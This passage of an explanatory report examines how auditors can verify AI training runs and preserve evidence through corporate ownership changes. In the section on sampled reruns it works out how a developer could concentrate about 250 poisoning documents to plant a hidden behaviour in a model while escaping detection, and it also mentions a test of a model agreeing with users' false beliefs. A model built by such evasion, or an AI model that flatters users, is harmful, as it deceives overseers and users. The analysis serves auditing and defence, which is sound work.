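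The same team tested whether a verifier could look for odd statistics in the log instead of rerunning parts of the training. On three small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights, the statistics exposed tampering that strongly affected every update. But when a forger filled the log with statistics copied from honest training, every statistical detector missed the forgery, and only rerunning parts of the training caught it. Loss curves like those Upstage presented in January are therefore much weaker evidence than checkpoints and batches that an outsider can rerun.

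### Two early methods and their weaknesses

In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves checkpoints during training, along with the data used between them. A verifier then reruns the training between some of the checkpoints and checks that the resulting weights are close to the saved ones. According to Nguyen and colleagues, later researchers showed that a dishonest developer could forge records that pass this check with less work than honest training takes.

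Proof-of-training-data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud introduced in 2023, relies on the fact that a model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just seen. A verifier looks for this effect in the checkpoints and compares it with the declared order of the data. The check takes fairly little compute, but it mainly shows that the declared data was used. Liu and Sharma found that it could not reliably detect extra, undeclared data, a weakness it shares with the statistical data tests described earlier.

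*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods against an attacker who knew the rules and pushed the training in a chosen direction without exceeding the verifier's tolerance. Each method failed in at least one setting. Proof-of-learning failed even when the developer had saved a checkpoint after every update.

### Why ordinary runs do not replay exactly

Proof-of-learning accepts results that are close but not identical because the order of addition affects rounding. If a computer keeps four significant digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, 1,000.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Training hardware works in binary but has the same problem. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in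 different orders.

Donaghy and colleagues list several other causes. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, and others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Different chips produce different random numbers from the same seed, and changing the number of GPUs usually changes which examples go into each batch. The "deterministic mode" in common training software makes a run repeatable on the same machine but not on a different one, such as an auditor's.

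A verifier can tolerate these differences, or the developer can remove them. Su and colleagues took the first approach. They ran the declared training on several kinds of GPU, measured how much the gradients (the calculated changes to the weights) differed between honest runs, and rejected anything beyond that range. With fixed training settings, they wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest intervals and caught every attack they tried, including skipped data and training at lower precision than agreed. The checks added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial measurements.

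Their method aims to detect only deviations large enough to show up in the gradients. It is also meant for a customer who hires another company to fine-tune a model and specifies the data and procedure. A committee with an honest majority does the checking. When an outsider audits a developer's own model, there is no such customer, so someone else would have to confirm the specification and the permitted range.

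### What fully open releases allow

An auditor of a fully open release such as OLMo, Apertus or Marin can search the training data, read the code that filtered it and see what the reward function scored. These checks answer many questions that auditors of closed models need a court order to answer.

Outsiders can also rerun part of the training, as Banaei and colleagues did with OLMo 2 1B. An auditor could start from one published checkpoint, rerun the training up to a later one, and check whether the resulting weights are close to the published ones. A large difference would need an explanation, but a close match would not rule out a small deviation, such as a few hundred added documents. Fully open releases therefore give strong evidence of what the developer did, but not proof that the released weights came only from the published data and code.

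### Open-1B: replaying any step exactly

The company Gensyn trained Open-1B to close that gap. Donaghy and colleagues pretrained the 1.61-billion-weight model on 400 billion tokens from four public datasets, making 80,957 updates with 48 GPUs. They removed the sources of variation. Their software, RepOps, performs every addition in a fixed order and rounds the same way on every supported chip. The order of the training data depends only on the datasets and a published seed, so it doesn't change with the number of GPUs.

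The team hashed the batches, gradients, weights and optimiser state at every update and published a checkpoint every 100 updates. To check an update, an auditor downloads the last checkpoint before it and reconstructs the batches from the seed. One machine then does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn and combines the results in the same order as the original cluster. If the hash matches, the update is identical bit for bit, so the auditor does not have to decide how much difference to tolerate. If it does not match, the auditor knows at which update the two runs diverged.

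The developers used the same check themselves. Engineering problems interrupted the run, which they completed in seven segments. Each time they restarted from an earlier checkpoint, they compared the hashes of the repeated updates with the original hashes.

Gensyn's published speeds give a rough idea of what an audit takes. A machine with eight H100 GPUs processes about 42,100 tokens a second, and a typical update uses 4.72 million tokens. One H100 would therefore need:

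8 × 4,720,000 / 42,100 ≈ 900 seconds

Replaying one update takes about 15 minutes. Because the published checkpoints are 100 updates apart, reaching and checking an update just before the next checkpoint would take about a day. Replaying the whole run would take nearly two and a half years on one H100 and far longer on a laptop. The team therefore suggests that many volunteers each check a few updates. Until the volunteers have covered the whole run, the conclusion depends on which updates they chose.

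Exact replay made the training much slower. On six machines, the reproducible software processed 217,500 tokens a second, 5.2 times slower than optimised standard software at 1,136,000. The team's summary figure of roughly five times is based on this comparison, which leaves out hashing. With a hash at every update, the speed fell to 169,400 tokens a second, 6.7 times slower than the standard software. Much of the slowdown from hashing comes from moving data off the GPUs, which the team expects to avoid in future.

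The team also trained with low-precision arithmetic to save time, and the model's predictions were somewhat worse than those of the same design trained at higher precision. The team used only a tenth as many tokens as Ai2 used for OLMo 2 1B, and the model averaged 50.1 on a standard set of ten tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B. A commercial developer would probably not accept these drawbacks for a leading model today.

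The method also requires the developer to hand over all its data and code, which most companies would do only for a contracted auditor or a regulator, if at all. Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps proprietary, so an auditor who uses it depends partly on the developer's own software. The release covers only pretraining, so a company that fine-tuned Open-1B would need new records of everything it did to the model.

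### Training Witnesses: a certificate from a private run

Liu and Sharma designed their system for developers who want to keep their methods private. A program runs alongside the training code and writes a record of each update. The record contains hashes of the batch and short codes for the weights and optimiser state before and after the update. It also contains a hash of the previous record, so nobody can change an earlier record without breaking the chain.

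After the program records an update's result, a calculation based on that record decides whether to rerun the update. In the experiments, 1% of updates were rerun. The rerun happens on the developer's own computers shortly after the original, so the developer doesn't have to store a checkpoint for every update or reproduce the update on different hardware. The outside verifier only checks the finished chain of records, called a certificate, without repeating any training. It can do this on one processor core.

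The certificate also contains a hash of every passage of a fixed length in the training data. The owner of a patients' forum could hash the forum's posts the same way and look for matches. If there were none, and the certificate was sound, that would be good evidence that the developer hadn't used the posts word for word in that run. The statistical tests described earlier can't provide such evidence. But the hashes match only identical wording, so the search would miss posts that another model had paraphrased before training.

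#### How many false updates a sample will miss

Suppose a developer secretly uses different data in k updates, and the program reruns each update with a probability of 1%. The chance that all k escape is:

0.99ᵏ

With 10 false updates, the chance of missing all of them is about 0.90, so the developer would usually go undetected. With 500, it is about 0.007. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 10 false updates, the program would have to rerun about 26% of all updates, which would take much more computation.

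In Liu and Sharma's tests, detection rates closely matched their theory, and the system was nearly certain to detect attacks large enough to poison a model. But the tests spread the false data evenly over the training run, and a careful attacker could concentrate it instead. In the experiments described earlier, about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour. A developer that put one in each of 250 updates would have about an 8% chance of escaping detection, compared with 99% if it put them all in a single update. A typical Open-1B update could easily hold them, since it contains 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Concentrating the documents might make the poisoning less effective, but an auditor shouldn't count on the developer to spread them out.

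#### What the weight sketch adds

The short code for the weights is a hash of a sketch, a compressed version of the weights that is quick to compute. For each weight matrix W, the program calculates:

sketch = W × Q

Q is a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns than W. If Q has l columns, changing l or fewer weights in a row of W will change the sketch. With 20 columns, for example, a hidden change to a row would have to alter at least 21 of its weights.

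The sketch after each update also has to match the sketch before the next. If a developer made even one unrecorded update, or edited the weights after training, the sketches would almost certainly not match. The program can detect this without rerunning anything.

It adds much less when the developer trains on a different batch from the one it declared and accurately records the resulting weights. Those sketches match from one update to the next, so only a rerun can show that the declared batch would have produced different weights. If the developer makes ten such updates, the chance that none is caught is still about 90%.

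The formal guarantee is weaker still. When the program reruns an update, it compares the sketches and one randomly chosen weight, not every weight. If a developer found a change that did not affect the sketch, the proven limit on its chance of escaping would be about:

1 − 0.01 × (minimum number of changed weights / total number of weights)

For a change to one row of a model with 2 billion weights, this is almost exactly 1. Such a change seems hard to exploit in practice. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a 100-million-weight model's behaviour on chosen text while keeping the sketch the same, and the sketch exposed every attempt they reported. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of attack on one small model.

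#### The cost and the trust it requires

The system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a model with 2.02 billion weights trained on two GPUs. Liu and Sharma measured this over 100 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what Gensyn used for Open-1B, and the overhead might differ on a large cluster.

The main weakness is that the recording program runs on a computer the developer controls. The formal proof assumes a cryptographic guarantee that nobody has altered the program. To save time, the working version instead relies on obfuscation, which makes the program hard to understand or modify. Liu and Sharma acknowledge that this is an engineering assumption and describe part of the protection as "best-effort". This protection may be enough for their public leaderboard of research models, but a large company would have skilled engineers and perhaps a strong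 commercial reason to break it.

The verifier also needs the starting weights and has to assume that nobody has hidden information in them. Otherwise, a developer could do its undeclared training first and present the result as the starting point.

A developer could also repeat a dishonest run until the random checks happened to miss every false update. To prevent this, the verifier has to register each attempt and count an abandoned run as a failure. Liu and Sharma argue that repetition would be impractical anyway because it would take about 100 full training runs. But the register is still essential, because the number of runs depends on how much the developer cheats. With 10 false updates, the first attempt would usually escape detection, whereas with 500 it would take about 150 attempts on average.

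### Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data or weights. Anyone can usually check the proof within seconds, and its security depends on mathematics instead of on a program the developer can tamper with. However, producing the proof takes a lot of computation.

Early systems worked only on small networks. *zkDL* (2023) could prove an update of a network with 10 million weights in under a second. Kaizen, a 2024 system with a different design, took about 15 minutes per update on VGG-11, an image-recognition network, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that this was a simplified version of VGG-11 with 10 million weights.

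Newer systems can handle much larger models, but only for fine-tuning that leaves most of the weights unchanged. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports proofs for models with 3 to 13 billion weights in which training changed only a LoRA add-on. Proving one update took about two to four minutes on a single GPU, roughly 1,000 times as long as the update itself. For a 7-billion-weight model, proving one update used about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and the proof fitted on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the system processed one layer at a time.

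With optimised standard software, the six machines could have processed the 400 billion tokens used for Open-1B in about four days. A slowdown of 1.19 times would raise this to just under five days, exact replay with hashing to 27 days, and a slowdown of 1,000 times to about 11 years. The 11-year figure is only an illustration, since proving updates to all the weights could take longer and better hardware could shorten the time. Liu and Sharma mention a 2026 proposal by Peigné and colleagues to prove frontier training with dedicated hardware, but describe it as a formal sketch.

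Proofs that require less computation establish less. In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to a finished model's weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. For a 13-billion-weight model, the operations they covered took 131 seconds to prove. This could give an auditor of a closed model the probabilities needed for membership inference, but it does not show how the developer trained the model. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) links a model to a dataset that an authority has signed, without proving each update. This link is evidence that the model learned from the approved dataset, but it does not rule out training on other data.

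These proofs also don't hide everything a developer might want to protect. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that a proof of training essentially reveals the training procedure, because the public method for checking the proof has to encode it. This would help an auditor, but companies often treat the procedure as a trade secret.

Trusted hardware is faster. Some chips can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to tamper with. The chip then issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program by its hash. An auditor who trusts the chip maker and the protection can use the attestation to confirm that the approved training code ran. Su and colleagues cite recent research showing that AI workloads in such hardware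 can still be vulnerable to attack.

The most widely available enclaves are in CPUs, not GPUs, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that training a large model entirely inside such an enclave is often impractical. It proposes keeping the weights and the checking program in the enclave while an unprotected GPU does the heavy calculations. The enclave repeats a random sample of the GPU's work. This brings back the sampling problem, because a few false results may go undetected.

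| Method | Added cost | Largest model tested | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay (Open-1B) | 6.7 times the time, with hashing | 1.6 billion weights, full pretraining | The replay software and, unless volunteers cover every update, the sample |
| Training Witnesses | Up to 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory | 2.0 billion weights, cost measured over 100 million tokens | A recording program on the developer's computers |
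| Zero-knowledge proof of each update | About 1,000 times the time | 13 billion weights, add-on only | The cryptography, and that the proof covers the right procedure |
| Trusted hardware | Low on suitable chips; often impractical for large models in an ordinary processor | No directly comparable test | The chip maker and the chip's protections |

Training Witnesses is the only one of the first three that a developer could plausibly add to a large run without greatly raising its cost, but it also requires the most trust from the auditor. Its recording program could run in trusted hardware, so that the developer would have to defeat the chip's protection as well as the obfuscation. Or a contracted auditor could install the program and watch over the computer it runs on.

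### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that a developer used the declared data does not show that the data were lawful, accurate or suitable. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, give the example of a weather report. A trusted computer can confirm that a program fetched the report from a particular website, but not that the report was accurate. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, let a developer include the licence for each data source in its commitments. The developer then can't change a licence entry without detection, but the entry may have been wrong from the start, so an auditor would still have to check it with the rights holder.

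The records also leave out the reasons for a developer's choices. Nguyen and colleagues let a researcher try any number of designs in private and submit only the preferred one for checking. A company could likewise test 20 mixtures of data, choose the one that made users spend the most time with the model, and obtain a valid certificate for the final run. To learn why it chose that mixture, an auditor needs the results of the other 19 and the staff messages discussing them.

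Reinforcement learning is harder to check because each update depends on scores from a separate program or model. If the developer records the scores as part of the batch, a certificate can confirm that the developer trained on those scores, but not that the grader produced them or what instructions the grader had. The developer would also need to commit to the grader's weights and instructions, and let the verifier rerun some of the grading. Similarly, a hash can show that synthetic text hasn't changed since it was recorded, but the auditor needs separate evidence of which model wrote it.

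Finally, a developer can't produce these certificates for a run unless it kept the necessary records during training. Retraining the model with proper records would normally yield different weights, and therefore a different version. For a version trained without such records, the auditor has to work with whatever ordinary logs, checkpoints and approvals the developer kept.

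## What a change of owner or controller does to the evidence

Ordinary logs, checkpoints and approvals can disappear when the company that holds them changes owners. A change of control is any change in who can decide how to train, document or release a model, with or without a sale. It doesn't alter the weights of a finished version, so most of what an auditor has already established about that version remains true. But different people may hold the other records, answer questions about them and decide how to train the next version.

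### Six kinds of change

In most acquisitions and mergers, the buyer takes over the developer's shares. The developer becomes a subsidiary and keeps its contracts, files and legal duties, although its new parent can replace the staff who deal with them. In an asset sale, which is common in bankruptcy, the buyer picks what it wants, such as the weights and the brand, and leaves the rest with a company that may soon close. An auditor should find out early which kind of deal it is, because that determines whom to ask for records.

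| Kind of change | Usually survives | May not survive | Who has the legal duties afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition or merger | The developer's files and contracts | Key staff; voluntary commitments | The developer, under a new parent |
| Corporate restructuring | Files and most staff | The old rules on who appoints directors or stops a release | The same business, sometimes as a new legal entity |
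| Licence and hiring deal | The company, its files and its contracts | Staff memory of how earlier versions were trained | The original developer; the licensee for whatever it builds |
| Bankruptcy sale | Court filings; whatever the buyer chose | Auditors' contracts; promises to users; records nobody bought | The buyer for what it offers next; the old company for the past, while it exists |
| Government direction | The order, if it is public | Any data or model that the order withdraws or destroys | The developer |
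| Loss of key staff or funding | Documents and weights, while someone pays to store them | Unwritten reasons for decisions; paid audits | The developer |

Copies that outsiders already hold survive all six. These include downloaded weights, archived documents, saved test results and hashes. Access to a closed model is much less secure, because whoever controls the service can withdraw a version at any time.

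Government orders can destroy evidence as well as produce it. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes two cases brought by the US Federal Trade Commission. A 2022 order required WW International and its Kurbo programme to destroy certain children's data and any models they had built from personal information that Kurbo had collected from children under 13. An order against Everalbum, which ran a photo app, required the destruction of models built from biometric data. Such orders stop a company from profiting from data it misused, but nobody can test a model once it has been destroyed. An auditor who learns of an order before then could ask the agency to keep the hashes, the list of training files and any test results.

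### xAI and Cursor

xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, according to The AI Track's *SpaceX and xAI Merge in Deal Valuing Company at Over $1 Trillion*. Elon Musk controlled both companies, but until then they were legally separate, so a licence or payment for users' posts could have left a record. Transfers within one company may leave neither, which makes it harder to trace undeclared data through invoices. The EU form also treats user data from a developer's own products separately from licensed data. The same posts could therefore move from one field to another because of the merger.

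SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced on 2 February 2026 that it had bought xAI (O'Brien, 2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion* cites Nevada company records that date the transaction to the same day and list SpaceX as managing member of X.AI Holdings. An auditor can therefore use a public register to establish who took control and when. But *xAI Blasts Off* reports that the companies did not disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether SpaceX promised to keep xAI's training records or let anyone examine them.

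Grok's restrictions on editing images show how the timing of tests can mislead an auditor. In January 2026 California's attorney general opened an investigation into sexual images that people had made with Grok without the subjects' consent. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) records that he ordered the company on 16 January to stop creating and distributing such images. xAI tightened the restrictions that month, according to The AI Track. An auditor who tested Grok in December and again in March might have credited SpaceX with the stricter rules, although xAI introduced them before its sale to SpaceX.

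SpaceX has bought Cursor, the maker of the Composer models, but reports give several dates for the purchase. In April, SpaceX had the right to buy the company or to pay $10 billion to work with it (Associated Press, *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race*, 2026). The two companies signed a binding deal in June (Dina, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*, 2026). Nordqvist dates the merger to 14 August, when Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX (*SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, 2026).

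None of these dates cleanly separates Cursor's independent models from the later ones. In its announcement of the closing, Cursor (2026) traced the acquisition to an April partnership on model training. It described Grok 4.6, released on 12 August, as an early look at what the companies could build together. An auditor who divided the models at the closing date would place this joint work before SpaceX's involvement. Three periods make more sense: before April, from April to the closing, and after the closing. Composer 2 came out in March without any mention of its Kimi base, so there is no reason in the public dates to blame SpaceX for that omission.

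Cursor also announced on 13 August that it had earned AIUC-1, a certification for the security and reliability of AI agents. A customer relying on the certification should ask which models the assessors examined and whether they will return now that the company has a new owner.

A takeover can also make some evidence easier to get. Dina notes that SpaceX signed the Cursor deal days after it went public. As a listed company, SpaceX has to publish accounts and explain its top executives' pay, which xAI and Anysphere did not have to do as private companies. But the figures may combine Grok and Composer with much larger businesses.

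### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI changed its structure in 2025 without selling the company. Until then, a non-profit controlled a business that capped investors' profits. OpenAI planned to replace investors' capped interests with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The law firm Kelley Drye reports that in September the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to the board that the plan "is subject to review".

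They allowed it to go ahead in October, after OpenAI accepted conditions. The non-profit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' returns. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes.

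The conditions apply to some OpenAI versions and not to others. An auditor investigating the GPT-4o update of April 2025 has to find out who could have stopped it under the old structure. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the auditor can start from the conditions and ask whether the committee reviewed the release and what it decided. The conditions prove that the committee can stop a release, but not that it has ever considered doing so.

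Evidence about incentives must also come from the right period. Removing the cap increased what investors could gain from a very successful model, so an early 2025 account of their interests would be out of date for GPT-6 Astra. Promises to an attorney general are harder to abandon quietly than a voluntary safety framework, which makes them better evidence of how OpenAI is likely to be governed. They do not cover training data or reward signals, so they provide no evidence about either.

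### Character.AI loses its founders

In August 2024, Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its language model technology, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google (Cai, 2024, *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*). According to Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, Google also hired about 20% of the staff and paid $3 billion for the licence. Character.AI continued to operate independently, so a search for a new owner would not have revealed these changes.

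The loss of staff memory could still have been serious. Suppose three employees knew why a reward signal had a particular weight. If a fifth of the staff had left at random, the chance of losing all three would have been:

0.2³ = 0.8%

Google hired the founders and presumably other people who knew how to train models, so the chance of losing everyone who understood such a decision was probably much higher than if it had hired at random.

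The company disclosed a change in its training. Willison (2024) quotes its statement that it had needed to pretrain its own models at first, but now saw an advantage in "making greater use of third-party LLMs alongside our own". CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal* reports that the company would put more effort into post-training, on either its own models or external ones. The company didn't say which versions would use which base, so an auditor needs a new lineage test for each version released after the deal.

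Character.AI attributed the change to the growing supply of pretrained models. Losing the people who had trained its own models may have been another reason, but the evidence for that is mostly timing.

Former staff can still be a source of evidence. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* against Character.AI also names both founders, who no longer work there, as defendants. If the case reaches discovery, the state's lawyers could seek documents and testimony from them.

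### Character.AI goes to auction

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It wanted to sell or license substantially all its assets free of existing claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Disney offered $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition made the opening bid for most of the rest. Its purchase would include all the AI models and their weights, users' account details and chats, nine patents, and 55 contracts (Rijo, *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*, 2026).

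Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court has not yet approved either deal and is due to consider them on 7 and 8 December. Character.AI expects both to close around the end of the month.

Bankruptcy has made far more of this transaction public than SpaceX disclosed about buying xAI. Anyone can read the list of assets, the opening price and the contract on the court docket. The bidder's identity took longer to emerge. Delaware's register showed that Smirks and Pangs was formed the day before Character.AI selected it, but not who was behind it. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Character.AI asked the court to keep the financial sponsor confidential. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would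 never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then named the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

The most useful material may still be private. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) states that the company gave bidders information about its safety failures and legal risks that it had not shared with the court, the states or users. Buyers routinely inspect such files before a sale. An outside auditor usually can't, but can tell a regulator or litigant who could request them that the files exist.

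Jones, relaying the states' court filings, writes that Character.AI told its proposed buyer it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents and policies applied. The statement covers only transferred data and is limited to "material respects". Even so, such records would let an auditor answer many questions that testing the models could not.

The assurance about training records is weaker evidence than it may appear. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, explains that the company's contractual promises about consent, age checks and regulators expire when the sale closes. The assurance about training records is probably among them. If so, the buyer has to find any error before closing, and the seller has less reason to check the statement than if it could be sued over it for two years. An auditor should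 therefore ask for the records themselves.

The company's promises to users would not automatically bind the new owner either. Constantin reports that Character.AI's privacy policy said it did not sell personal information for money. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's standard sale contract included none of them. The later, signed contract required the court to find that the buyer had no liability for users' interactions with Character.AI before the sale. Character.AI says that Smirks and Pangs will maintain its safety and privacy standards, but outsiders would need the court's final order to know what the buyer must do.

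The buyer will not receive accounts belonging to users under 18 or the data linked to them, but this doesn't show whether the models learned from those users' chats. Character.AI discloses that it trains on users' interactions, and Jones points out that deleting chats does not remove what a model has learned from them. The states asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data as well as the data itself.

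Because of the exclusion, the buyer will receive the weights but not the young users' chats, which will stay behind or be deleted. An auditor would need those chats for an extraction or membership test. The court's case file includes the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson. An auditor could ask her or the states to seek an order preserving the training file lists and hashes of the excluded chats. The hashes would let someone check later whether an exact chat appeared in a training file, without giving the buyer the chat's text.

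Staff might not move to the new owner with the files. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the proposed contract required Smirks and Pangs to hire only one Character.AI employee, its top lawyer. The buyer may choose to hire engineers too, but an auditor with questions about an old reward signal should try to ask the current staff before the sale closes.

An earlier change to Character.AI's website is much harder to interpret. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors companies' policies, recorded that a link called "About our Model Training" disappeared from the footer of the company's Safety Center on 16 June, four months before the bankruptcy. The archive proves that the link disappeared, but not that the company was trying to hide something from buyers or regulators. Companies remove links for many reasons, and Jones could still cite a training disclosure from Character.AI in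 November.

### What to do before and after the change

An auditor who waits for a sale to be announced may have very little time. Character.AI's deadline for objections to the sale was 18 November, 37 days after it filed for bankruptcy. The work falls into five steps:

1. **Archive the public documents.** Save the training summary, system card, safety framework, privacy policy and changelog, with their dates and hashes.
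2. **Preserve the version.** Download open weights. For a closed model, save answers to a fixed set of questions, with the settings and the time of each answer.
3. **Ask the current holder to keep the private records.** Name them individually, such as the training file list, the grader's instructions and the release approval.
4. **Date each version against the change.** Find out when the developer collected the data, finished each stage of training and approved the release.
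5. **Repeat the tests.** Run the same questions on the old version and on any new one.

ConductAtlas's record of Character.AI's May 2026 privacy policy is a useful example of the first step. It includes the policy's date, the capture date, a link to a copy in the Wayback Machine (a public web archive) and a SHA-256 hash. The archive dates the copy independently of the auditor.

The third step works much better if a contract already covers it. An auditor working under an agreement with a developer should try to include change-of-control terms that specify which records the developer must keep and for how long, require notice before a sale, and let the auditor finish the work under a new owner. The terms should also cover access to old versions, since a right to inspect "current models" could become useless if the new owner withdraws them.

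Even a good contract may not survive a bankruptcy. The buyer chooses which contracts to take over, and an auditor whose agreement isn't among them may have only a claim for money against a company that can't pay its debts. It is safer for the developer to deposit the hashes, file lists and approvals with a neutral custodian while it is still solvent. The custodian could keep the most sensitive files encrypted and release them only under agreed conditions. If the new owner later produces a training log, the auditor can check whether it matches the deposited hash.

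For the fourth step, the release date is often a poor guide. Ai2 needed about a month and a half for the main part of Olmo 3's pretraining alone, so a similar model released four weeks after a sale would be mostly the previous owner's work. The closing date can be misleading too, as with Cursor. Character.AI's sale notice mentions a transition services agreement with Disney dated 18 September, more than three weeks before the bankruptcy. An auditor should ask what the agreement covered, though its existence doesn't show that Disney influenced any model.

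It helps to record separately what changed, when it changed and what evidence there is of the cause. Character.AI's statement about third-party models documents a change in its training plans, and the missing footer link documents one in its website. Showing that a particular deal caused either change requires further evidence, such as a message or a dated plan.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer finishes pretraining a base model in January and releases version 3.0 in March. An auditor examines it thoroughly in April. A buyer takes control on 1 June, post-trains the January base again in July and releases the result as version 3.1 in September.

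| Evidence from the April audit | Still valid for 3.0? | Carries over to 3.1? | What 3.1 needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Yes | Yes, if 3.1 started from the same base | A record of the starting weights' hash |
| Post-training data | Yes | No | A new file list, including any user data that came with the sale |
| Lineage | Yes | Only for the base | Tests for merging; records of which models wrote new training data |
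| Reward signals | Yes | No | The signals, weights and grader instructions used in July |
| Governance | Yes, as history | No | The new approvers, their incentives and the framework in force in September |
| Behaviour tests | Yes, with the same settings | No | The same tests on 3.1 |

The sale itself did not change version 3.0. If the weights are open, the auditor can prove that a copy is unchanged by checking its hash. If they are closed, the new owner could change the system prompt or serve other weights under the old name, so the auditor has to compare new answers with those saved in April.

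Suppose the auditor had asked version 3.0 about 500 false beliefs and found that it agreed with the user 40 times, or 8%. After the sale, the endpoint for 3.0 agrees 42 times (8.4%) and version 3.1 agrees 90 times (18%). To judge whether two rates differ by more than chance, the auditor can calculate:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[2p(1 − p) / n]

Here p is the average of the two rates and n is the number of answers from each version. For 3.0 before and after the sale, z is about 0.2, which chance could easily produce. For 3.0 and 3.1 after the sale, z is about 4.5, far above the usual threshold of 1.96. The first result does not prove that 3.0 is unchanged, because a test of this size would often miss an increase of less than about five percentage points.

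Comparing the weights could give false reassurance here. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 share a base, so their lineage score would probably be close to 1, as it was for LLaMA 2 and Meta's chat version of it. That score would support carrying over the evidence on pretraining data, but it would not show that the two versions had similar post-training.

A new owner could change what training favours without changing the list of reward signals. In the earlier invented example, raising the weight of user feedback from 20% to 50% would make training favour the flattering answer. A good result for 3.0 is therefore weak evidence about 3.1.

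The test results also don't show that the new owner caused the increase in agreement, because versions can differ greatly without any change of control, as Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think did. An auditor could compare several earlier versions to see how much the agreement rate usually changed between releases. If it often changed by ten points under the old owner, a similar rise after the sale is weak evidence that the sale had an effect.

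To find the cause, the auditor needs the July reward settings and any plans for 3.1 from before June. If the old team had already chosen those settings in May, the new owner may only have carried out their plan. The new owner would still have approved the release in September, and the auditor should ask whether it had seen the higher agreement rate by then.

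## Why later versions are often harder to audit

A later version can be harder to audit than an earlier one even when the same people run the company. Its developer may publish less about it, and it may depend on more previous models, each with gaps in its record.

### How far disclosure has fallen

The best-known evidence that AI companies are disclosing less is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford and other universities score companies' disclosures about their leading models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

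*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators include whether a company discloses the size of its training data and whether it names the models its own model derives from. A company earns a point by disclosing specific enough information, even if nobody has checked it. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled the rest by discussion, then let the companies respond, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

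Much of the 17-point fall came from a change in which companies the team scored. Nine companies appear in both years, and in 2025 they averaged 49.2. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) scored 32, 26, 14 and 14, which brought the overall average down to:

(9 × 49.2 + 32 + 26 + 14 + 14) / 13 ≈ 40.7

The newcomers therefore account for about 8.5 points, or half of the fall. The nine returning companies dropped by only five to six points on average. The remaining three points or so come from the departure of five companies that scored above average in 2024.

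Even the drop of five to six points is hard to interpret, because the team rewrote the indicators. Only nine stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were adapted from old ones. Some became harder to meet. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically optimised for. Others became easier, such as those that require a company to list only the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

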